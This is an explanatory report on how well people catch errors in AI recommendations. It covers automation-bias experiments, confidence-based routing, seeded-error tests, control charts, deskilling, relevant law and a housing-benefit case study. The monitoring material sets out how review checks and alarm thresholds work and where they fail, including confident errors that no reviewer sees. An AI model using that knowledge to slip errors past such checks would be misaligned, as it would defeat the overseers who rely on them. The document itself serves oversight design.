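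Changing the system had more effect than having people check it. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, although bias by nationality remained. Checking may have had less effect partly because participants saw one recommendation at a time, and a preference for one qualified applicant over another can look reasonable. In interviews, participants also put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some might have accepted a recommendation even if they had recognised it as biased.

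The decisions were part of a study, so no one got or lost a job or a loan. Real recruiters might be more careful because their decisions have consequences, or less careful because they have more applications to review. An employer could test this with its own records by comparing how often its staff override recommendations against men with how often they override recommendations against similarly qualified women.

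### Where reviewers added accuracy

The call workers and the judges both had information beyond the score, and both could override it, although the call workers sometimes needed permission. Yet the workers were better at avoiding wrong scores, while most judges' overrides were no better than chance. Extra information and the power to override therefore do not ensure that reviewers override the right scores.

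The most likely explanation is that only some of the groups could find errors by looking up facts. Call workers could check the record and discover that a score was based on a wrong fact, and the law students who checked default judgments also had a file to consult. Judges had to make better predictions than an algorithm whose inputs were mostly correct, often in a hearing of less than five minutes, and would never find out how the people they jailed would have behaved. The recruiters and bankers in the European experiment had no equivalent fact to look up, since each biased recommendation could look sound by itself.

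Reviewers may fail to use good advice even when it is specific and arrives during the consultation, as happened at Penda. Clinicians there began to resolve many more warnings after managers fixed the delays and worked with individual staff. But where most drug alerts are trivial, telling doctors to obey more of them would mostly produce unnecessary changes.

This explanation fits the cases, but it comes from a handful of studies that measured different things. The hotline study measured whether workers followed a score, the Kenyan study counted errors that physicians found in written notes, and the bail study estimated missed court dates and new arrests. Researchers could test the explanation directly by planting two kinds of error in the same system: statements that contradict a document the reviewer can open, and bad predictions based on accurate facts. If the explanation is right, the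 same reviewers should catch many more of the first kind.

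## Improving the review and watching it over time

### What the screen shows

If reviewers catch errors best when they can look up a fact, the review screen should show them that fact. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The participants were split into ten groups of about 72, and each group saw a different part of the assistant's work or none of it.

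The table covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdict was right for 60.5% of them.

| Shown to participants | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Quotations without a verdict helped participants when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Participants who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the assistant was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided participants when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments side by side neither helped nor hurt, possibly because participants ignored them.

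A quotation leaves the conclusion to the reviewer, and it can be accurate even when the assistant has misread it. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by the final verdict alone, so some of the "wrong" cases probably came with sound evidence. The overall gain from quotations is also less certain than a *p*-value of 0.023 would normally imply, because the experiment compared nine displays with no assistance. If none of them had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result this strong.

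The benefit did not last either. In a later round, the more practised participants judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1% at the start. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, made people less accurate. An organisation should therefore repeat its display test once its reviewers have some experience.

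Showing people a model's likely answers instead of evidence helped mainly when the model's main answer was right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions ranging from general knowledge to detecting deception. On 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model's main answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

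Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, although the figures don't show that wrong advice made people do worse than they did without it. The second answer gave little protection. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

Breaking a question into smaller ones for people to answer also had mixed results. It helped with questions about long texts but not with detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

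Reviewers take longer when they see evidence without a verdict, because they have to read it and reach their own conclusion. The system also has to find relevant sources, which is harder for a prediction about someone's future than for a factual claim.

### Warnings, prompts and judging first

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers how often the model is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this with 175 students, who classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 samples, and those 10 all had the same proportion of dark cells.

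| Told before the task | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on the same type of sample later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The first two messages contain the same information. The paper recommends emphasising errors, but the difference between the groups that received these two messages was well within what chance could produce. The only significant difference was between the students told about errors and those told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted task. The differences after the AI was removed were also within what chance could produce.

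The warning did not make students reject correct advice more often, but the task was so easy that they rarely made mistakes on samples with correct advice anyway. Students who heard nothing about accuracy later gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate, yet they followed wrong advice most often. A reviewer can know how often a model fails without knowing which output is wrong. In another experiment in the series, people with AI advice and a general warning still made more errors than people with no AI.

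A prompt attached to each case can give reviewers that missing information. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial with deliberately flawed diagnostic advice, tested such prompts in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). Seventy-two doctors with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models.

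Doctors with the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The prompts were presented as a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also gave doctors a second opinion on each case, so the gain may have come from that information as much as from greater care. The published summary doesn't separate cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong, so we can't tell whether the prompts also led doctors to reject good recommendations.

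Running three extra models for every case costs money, and it can create a new kind of over-reliance. If all four models make the same mistake, the light will be green. An evaluator should therefore seed some errors that the checking models miss and see whether reviewers still look for problems when the light is green.

Reviewers can also commit to their own answer before they see the model's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that this and similar ways of making people think reduced over-reliance, although people liked the most effective designs least. The heart-sound and apartment-price experiments did not clearly support answering first. Asking for a first answer on only a random tenth of cases limits the extra time and gives the evaluator a baseline of unaided answers, even if it doesn't improve decisions.

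### Sending only some cases to people

Instead of improving every review, an organisation can automate the cases where the model is confident and leave the rest to people. The difficulty is choosing where to draw the line. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a method for decisions with two possible answers. The model must first have calibrated confidence, which means that statements it rates 80% likely to be true are true 80% of the time. The method then works as follows:

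1. Show people the model's estimate for a range of cases and record how often they decide correctly at each level.
2. Compare this with how often the model would be right alone. An estimate of either 80% or 20% means that the model's best guess is right 80% of the time.
3. Automate the cases where the model does better alone and send people the others.

The first step measures all the relevant behaviour at once, so the designer doesn't need to know whether people distrust the model or stop paying attention. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system words it or which cases it doesn't show them.

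Agarwal and colleagues tried this using estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,501 people who checked statements drawn from Wikipedia. The results for three levels show how the choice works.

| Model's estimate that a statement is true | Model right alone | Person right after seeing the estimate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | Automate |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Ask a person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | Automate |

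The best policy automated cases where the model's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and had a predicted accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 73.3% for the model alone and 73.5% for people who saw its estimate for every statement. Hiding the estimates from the people who handled the uncertain cases lowered the prediction only to 74.8%. A second experiment with new participants tested five policies, and all the results were within 1.6 points of the predictions. Dividing the work between people and the model therefore produced nearly all the benefit of combining them, and showing people the model's estimate added almost nothing.

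The best division of work between people and AI depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, people should still handle a substantial but much smaller share of the statements, and that this would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. These people were members of the public, and specialists might improve accuracy more.

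Two equally accurate models can also need very different amounts of review. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI, developed a test of this called READY, which Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied to 16 AI systems. Each system answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated its confidence. READY accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the others to a person. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is then:

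(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

The researchers chose each system's threshold using half of the questions and tested it on the other half. They wanted each system to be right at least 76% of the time, with statistical confidence. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The third row is derived from the published figures.

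| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated accuracy of the whole arrangement | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. The size of the difference in review depends partly on the available thresholds, since systems tend to use only a few confidence values. Two other systems had identical accuracy, but the one with more informative confidence needed 61.9% review, compared with 33.9% for the other, because its nearest usable threshold gave much higher accuracy than the target required. A buyer should therefore compare systems at several accuracy targets.

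In READY, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases sent to them right, although these were the cases the systems found hardest. They did not measure human review. If reviewers were right only 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5's arrangement would still meet the target, but GPT-5.4's would not. An organisation that adopts the method should replace the 90% figure with its own reviewers' accuracy on the cases it would send them.

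### Confident errors

Routing by confidence saves work, but nobody sees the errors that a model makes confidently. In the Google DeepMind study, the assistant judged 1,918 sentences and people took over the 280 on which its confidence was 62% or lower. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Assistant's confidence | Sentences | Assistant's errors | Assistant's accuracy | People's accuracy |
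|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 111 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 125 | 92% | 82% |

More than half of the assistant's errors never reached a person. Even perfect reviewers of the 280 sentences would have brought overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Sending people the other 1,638 would have made matters worse if their answers had replaced the assistant's, because they were right less often on those sentences. (People's accuracy here is that of a majority vote among several participants.)

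With quotations to help, people raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues compare this with 89.3% in their first round, when people worked unaided, but some participants had more practice by the time they used the quotations. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the combined accuracy was 90.3% when practised people worked unaided in the last round.

A system can be confidently wrong partly because of how it measures confidence. This assistant answered each question up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. If it misreads a web page the same way every time, it will be wrong with 100% confidence. Models that state their own confidence have a similar problem. In the READY study, 16% to 26% of answers were wrong even among the half in which each system was most confident.

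A model's confidence can be least useful on the tasks where human help would matter most. Xu and colleagues found that on tasks about deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all their tasks, routing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The people were not specialists, who might have been right more often.

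Having people review the cases where the model is confident may not solve the problem, because they may pay less attention to them. Agarwal and colleagues' participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when it gave even odds. An organisation can reduce the risk by sending some cases to people regardless of the model's confidence, such as those that involve very large payments or are of a type the model has rarely seen. It has to check some of the outputs that nobody questioned to learn how many errors remain among the confident cases.

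### Watching the review from month to month

A review that works at first may stop working within months. The most useful safeguard is to have independent experts check a random sample of accepted outputs every month, including those that took effect automatically. Software picks the same number of outputs each time, using the same rule. If the rule changes, or managers choose outputs that look interesting, any trend in the results may only reflect how the sample was chosen.

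Suppose 20,000 outputs a month take effect without correction, and experts check 200 of them and find errors in four. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 5%, or 160 to 1,000 errors a month. After six months at the same rate, the interval narrows to about 1.3% to 3%. The sample therefore gives a good estimate of the rate of unseen errors over half a year, but is slow to show a sudden change.

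Seeded errors can reveal a change sooner because each one tests the reviewers. A team that sees 50 a month and normally catches 60% will usually catch between 23 and 37 of them. If it catches only 18, something has probably changed. The evaluator should regularly replace the seeded errors with new ones of similar difficulty, since reviewers may start to recognise the old ones.

Each reviewer will see too few seeded errors to judge one month at a time, but the evaluator can track each reviewer's correction rate on a control chart. This is a graph, long used in factories, with limits that show how far a rate normally varies by chance. For an average rate *p* and *n* outputs a month, the usual limits are:

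*p* ± 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a reviewer who checks 500 outputs a month and corrects 8% of them on average, limits set three standard deviations from that average are about 4.4% and 11.6%. A correction rate of 4% in one month would therefore need an explanation, while 6% would not. With these limits, a team of 20 such reviewers would produce a false alarm less than once a year. Limits of two standard deviations would produce about 11 a year, and people would soon ignore them.

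The chart is poor at detecting a slow decline. If this reviewer's true rate fell from 8% to 6%, each month would have only about a one in twenty chance of crossing the lower limit. A running total works better because over four months the evaluator would expect 160 corrections and find about 120. That shortfall of 40 is more than three times the standard deviation of 12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, formalises this idea.

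An alarm shows that something changed, but the cause could be the reviewer, the model or the cases. If every reviewer's correction rate falls in the same week, the model probably improved or the mix of cases changed. If only one reviewer's rate falls, the evaluator should send experts a sample of the outputs that reviewer accepted. Setting the average rate as a target is a mistake, because a reviewer can reach it by correcting outputs that were right.

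After a model update, the organisation needs to repeat the test before relying on the old results, because the new model may make different errors and 90% confidence may no longer correspond to the same accuracy. Under Chatrath and colleagues' rule, it runs the system again and repeats the whole test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kinds of case it handles. If only the target or the cost of review changes, it can calculate a new threshold from the existing results. A supplier may update a model without much notice, so the contract should require a warning and the log should record which version produced each output. The organisation can also check a larger random sample for the first few weeks after an update.

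### Loss of skill

Reviewers' ability can also decline, as Bainbridge warned about operators of automated plants. The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

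| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, done without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, done with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. We would expect this if the doctors had come to depend on the AI, but the study compared different patients at different times and did not randomly assign centres to use AI. In a reply, Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so tiredness could have lowered the rate. The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it before the AI arrived. Chance could explain that difference, but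 so could a change in the patients or the workload that affected both later groups.

Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to a system pointing things out, and that habit might be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign some centres to start using AI later and compare the unaided results of both groups over the same months.

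Organisations can test their own reviewers without waiting for such a study. In a random one in twenty cases, they can have the reviewer answer unaided, before seeing the model's output, and compare the answers with a reference standard. The reviewer then sees the output, so the person whose case it is can still benefit from it. Ten reviewers who each handle 500 cases a month would produce 3,000 unaided answers a year, enough to measure a team accuracy of 85% to within about 1.3 percentage points. The margin for one reviewer's accuracy over the year would be about 4 points, so a small decline in one person would take years to confirm.

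Unaided work may also help reviewers maintain their skill, but it's unclear how much practice they need. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and if they did lose skill, that amount of practice did not prevent it. Doing one case in twenty unaided may therefore be enough to detect a decline but not to prevent it. If the unaided results fall, the organisation can give reviewers more unaided cases, tell them what they missed, and see whether the results recover.

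## Deciding whether the review is good enough

After the measurements are complete, someone has to decide whether to use the system with its review, change the system or the review, or not use the system at all. Legal rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California describe the kind of review required, but none of the provisions below sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum residual error.

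### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
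- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The article's only numerical requirement is that, with some exceptions, two people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. The article lists what overseers must be able to do but doesn't set how often they must succeed. Gaube and colleagues warn that compliance criteria for human oversight are hard to turn into practical tests.

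The article does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law is now in force and delays many of the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards and guidelines before the duties apply. Those standards may contain more precise tests, but organisations that deploy systems before then have to choose their own.

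Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. Whether this right applies therefore depends partly on whether a reviewer was involved enough that the decision was not "solely" automated. In a 2019 post that draws on European guidance, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote that reviewers must weigh up the recommendation and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) adds that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. A high rate of agreement could also mean that the model is good, so results from seeded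 errors are better evidence of whether reviewers are assessing its output.

The UK has since written the idea into its own version of the GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Its example is a recruiting tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but studies the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, although a person made each one. An evaluator who looked only at the average review time might not notice how little attention the red candidates got. Offering a review afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the ICO's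 *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes a person's involvement in a decision from a later review on request.

The ICO's *Human review* has the most practical official list. The ICO expects reviewers to have enough authority and independence to challenge decisions, and enough time per case to do so. Organisations should log each override with its reasons, and document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance for their tests. The ICO also suggests having a manual fallback and running "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information, which are similar to seeded-error tests. Guidance from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, recommends monitoring how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why. Both regulators leave each organisation to choose the numbers.

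California's privacy rules cover technology that makes significant decisions about consumers without human involvement. The National Law Review explains that a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. According to the law firm Littler, a tool falls outside the rules if an employer's review meets this definition. Employers therefore have a strong incentive to appoint a reviewer but less reason to find out how well the review works. A conscientious reviewer could meet all three conditions and still miss most of the model's errors.

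### Can a requirement for review do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argued that the policies can make matters worse, because the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and so lets a public body adopt one it could not otherwise have defended. When the system does harm, the blame can fall on the caseworker who approved its output rather than on the officials who chose it.

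The experiments support part of this argument. Many reviewers missed most of the errors they were shown, but the law students who checked default judgments and the child-welfare hotline workers show that people can sometimes review well. Tests of reviewers cannot answer the political question of whether requiring oversight makes officials more willing to buy bad systems.

As a remedy, Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. They could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved their case. Under such a rule, naming a reviewer would no longer be enough to make a system acceptable.

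An agency that tests its own reviewers can choose easy cases or give them more time than they will have at work, so an independent evaluator should run the test. Even then, the test only measures how well reviewers apply the existing rules, and reviewers who perfectly apply an unlawful benefit rule will score 100%. Someone still has to decide whether the system's purpose and rules are acceptable.

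### Twelve assumptions to check

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published in September 2025, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. The table pairs each one with a check an evaluator could make.

| Mistaken assumption | What to check |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for | Its error rate on unusual cases |
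| It will hand unusual cases to a person | The share of them it hands over |
| Automation does not influence people's judgement | Their decisions with and without its advice |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | How many seeded errors that person catches |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | How many of their rejections stand |
| People and machines work better together | Results for people alone, the model alone and both |
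| Reviewers have the means to override the system | The time and steps a rejection takes |
| Explanations improve oversight | Errors caught with and without them |
| Oversight makes up for the system's defects | Residual error after review |
| Reviewers know what to do | Their answers on when to intervene in test cases |
| Reviewers are able to do it | Their unaided accuracy and response times |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | The targets and rewards they work under |

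Formal authority is the easiest of these to confirm on paper, but two of the EDPS's cases show why that isn't enough. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff could also override the system, but many processed notices without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy.

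The EDPS also describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system. Green worries about this kind of reliance on oversight. These cases show how review can fail, but the EDPS chose them as illustrations and gives no catch rates, so we can't estimate from them how often that happens.

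### Setting limits before seeing results

Because the law supplies no number, the organisation has to set one, and it should do so before the evaluation. Otherwise, it will be tempted to call whatever result it gets acceptable. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. The person responsible for the service sets a maximum residual error for each level of severity, in writing.
2. An evaluator measures the catch rate and false-correction rate, and tests whether reviewers understand the outputs and can intervene in time. The evaluator also measures how well staff and the model each do alone.
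3. The evaluator gives a confidence interval for each error rate. The upper end has to be below the limit, so that a small or inconclusive trial cannot count as a pass.
4. The person responsible names in advance the result that would suspend use, who can order the suspension and how the work would continue.

It helps to express a limit as a number of people. With 30,000 decisions a year, a 1% limit allows 300 wrong ones. The error rate of the existing process is a useful comparison, although that rate may also be too high.

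*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes indicators that an organisation can use as evidence and keep tracking after launch. The paper is about AI in software security, but most of the indicators would suit other fields.

| Question | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Are reviewers competent? | Unaided catch rate on seeded faults |
| Do they have enough time? | Median review time against the time available, and the length of the queue |
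| Are they still checking? | Seeded-fault catch rate over time, and override rate against the model's measured error rate |
| Can they stop the system? | Time to halt it in drills |

Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate "is not reviewing". That is too strong for a very accurate model. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 200 has an 82% chance of seeing no errors. For such a model, comparing the override rate with the error rate becomes useful only over thousands of outputs.

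Another of Ghanem's measures can show whether seeded errors are too easy to catch. It is the share of the model's own errors that a reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently seeded errors they miss. If reviewers miss 40% of the model's errors but only 20% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 2, and the seeded test makes the review look much better than it is. Ghanem predicts a higher ratio for people who see the model's answer before forming their own, and presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. The paper sets no acceptable values for any of these measures, leaving them to an "accountable owner".

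### An example: housing benefit

Suppose a city wants a model to recommend whether to pay or refuse housing benefit claims, with caseworkers reviewing every recommendation. A wrong refusal can cost a family its home, whereas the city can usually recover a wrong payment. The head of the service therefore allows wrong refusals in at most 1% of claims and wrong payments in at most 3%.

The evaluator starts with a random sample of 3,000 closed claims from employees. Experts establish the right decision for each claim without seeing what the model or the caseworkers decided. One group of caseworkers then reviews the model's recommendations, and another decides the same claims without the model. Nobody in either group has handled these claims before.

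| | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors before review | 60 | 90 |
| Errors that reviewers corrected | 48 (80%) | 45 (50%) |
| Errors that reviewers introduced | 6 | 9 |
| Errors left after review | 18 (0.6%) | 54 (1.8%) |
| 95% interval | 0.4% to 0.95% | 1.4% to 2.3% |
| Limit | 1% | 3% |
| Errors by staff without the model | 45 | 75 |

Both results are within the limits, and reviewers using the model made fewer errors than staff alone or the model alone. They changed only 15 of the model's 2,850 correct recommendations (0.5%) to wrong decisions. In a smaller trial of 500 claims, three wrong refusals would also be 0.6%, but the confidence interval would extend to about 1.75%, so the city could not have approved the system.

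The caseworkers also took a test of 20 claims, in which they had to identify a change to each claim that would reverse the model's recommendation. Eleven of the 12 reached the city's pass mark of 15, and the other needs more training before reviewing real claims. In all ten drills, staff stopped a batch of wrong refusal letters before the post left, but this result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, so the drills should continue.

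The remaining problem is time. Reviewers in the trial took an average of six minutes per claim. At that pace, the 600 employees' claims the city expects each week would take 60 hours to review. The planned rota provides 40 hours, or four minutes per claim, and the trial does not show how many errors reviewers would catch in that time. The city can use the model for these claims if it provides at least 60 hours of review a week, plus extra time for busy periods. Otherwise, it should repeat the trial with reviewers averaging four minutes per claim.

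The city also needs a condition for suspending the model. In the trial, reviewers refused 864 claims, 18 of them wrongly. If experts check 200 random refusals a month and the review keeps working as it did in the trial, they should find about four wrong ones. If reviewers accepted every recommendation, the experts would find about 14, because 60 of the model's 870 recommended refusals were wrong. The city decides to suspend the model if the experts find ten or more wrong refusals in a month. The chance of this is about 1% if the review works as it did in the trial, and nearly 90% if reviewers accept every recommendation. A named manager can order the suspension, and caseworkers then decide claims without the model. The city must keep enough trained staff to do this, or the manager will hesitate to give the order.

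The city runs the same trial on two other kinds of claim, with 3,000 of each. The table compares the number of wrong refusals.

| Type of claim | Staff alone | Model alone | Model with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 45 | 60 | 18 |
| Renewals | 30 | 9 | 33 |
| Self-employed people | 36 | 240 | 66 |

For renewals, review makes the results worse. Reviewers corrected six of the model's nine wrong refusals but turned 30 correct recommendations to pay into refusals. The city should therefore stop reviewing recommendations to pay and continue to review recommendations to refuse. On the trial's figures, this would leave three wrong refusals instead of 33. Wrong payments would rise from 36 to 51, or 1.7%. The upper end of the interval is 2.2%, which is still within the limit. The change also fits Ghanem's view that a system can have more autonomy when its actions are easy to reverse.

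The city noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it should test the pattern on a fresh sample. Payments that nobody reviews may also count as solely automated decisions, so before making the change, the city has to check that the law allows them and provide any safeguards it requires.

The city should stop using the model for self-employed people's claims. The review worked fairly well, since reviewers corrected 180 of the model's 240 wrong refusals and introduced only six. But 66 remained, or 2.2% of claims (interval 1.7% to 2.8%), while staff working without the model wrongly refused 36. Reviewers would have had to catch 95% of the model's errors to get down to the 18 wrong refusals left among employees' claims. Staff alone don't meet the 1% limit either, at 1.2%, so the city still needs to improve how it handles these claims, perhaps with better training or a simpler form.
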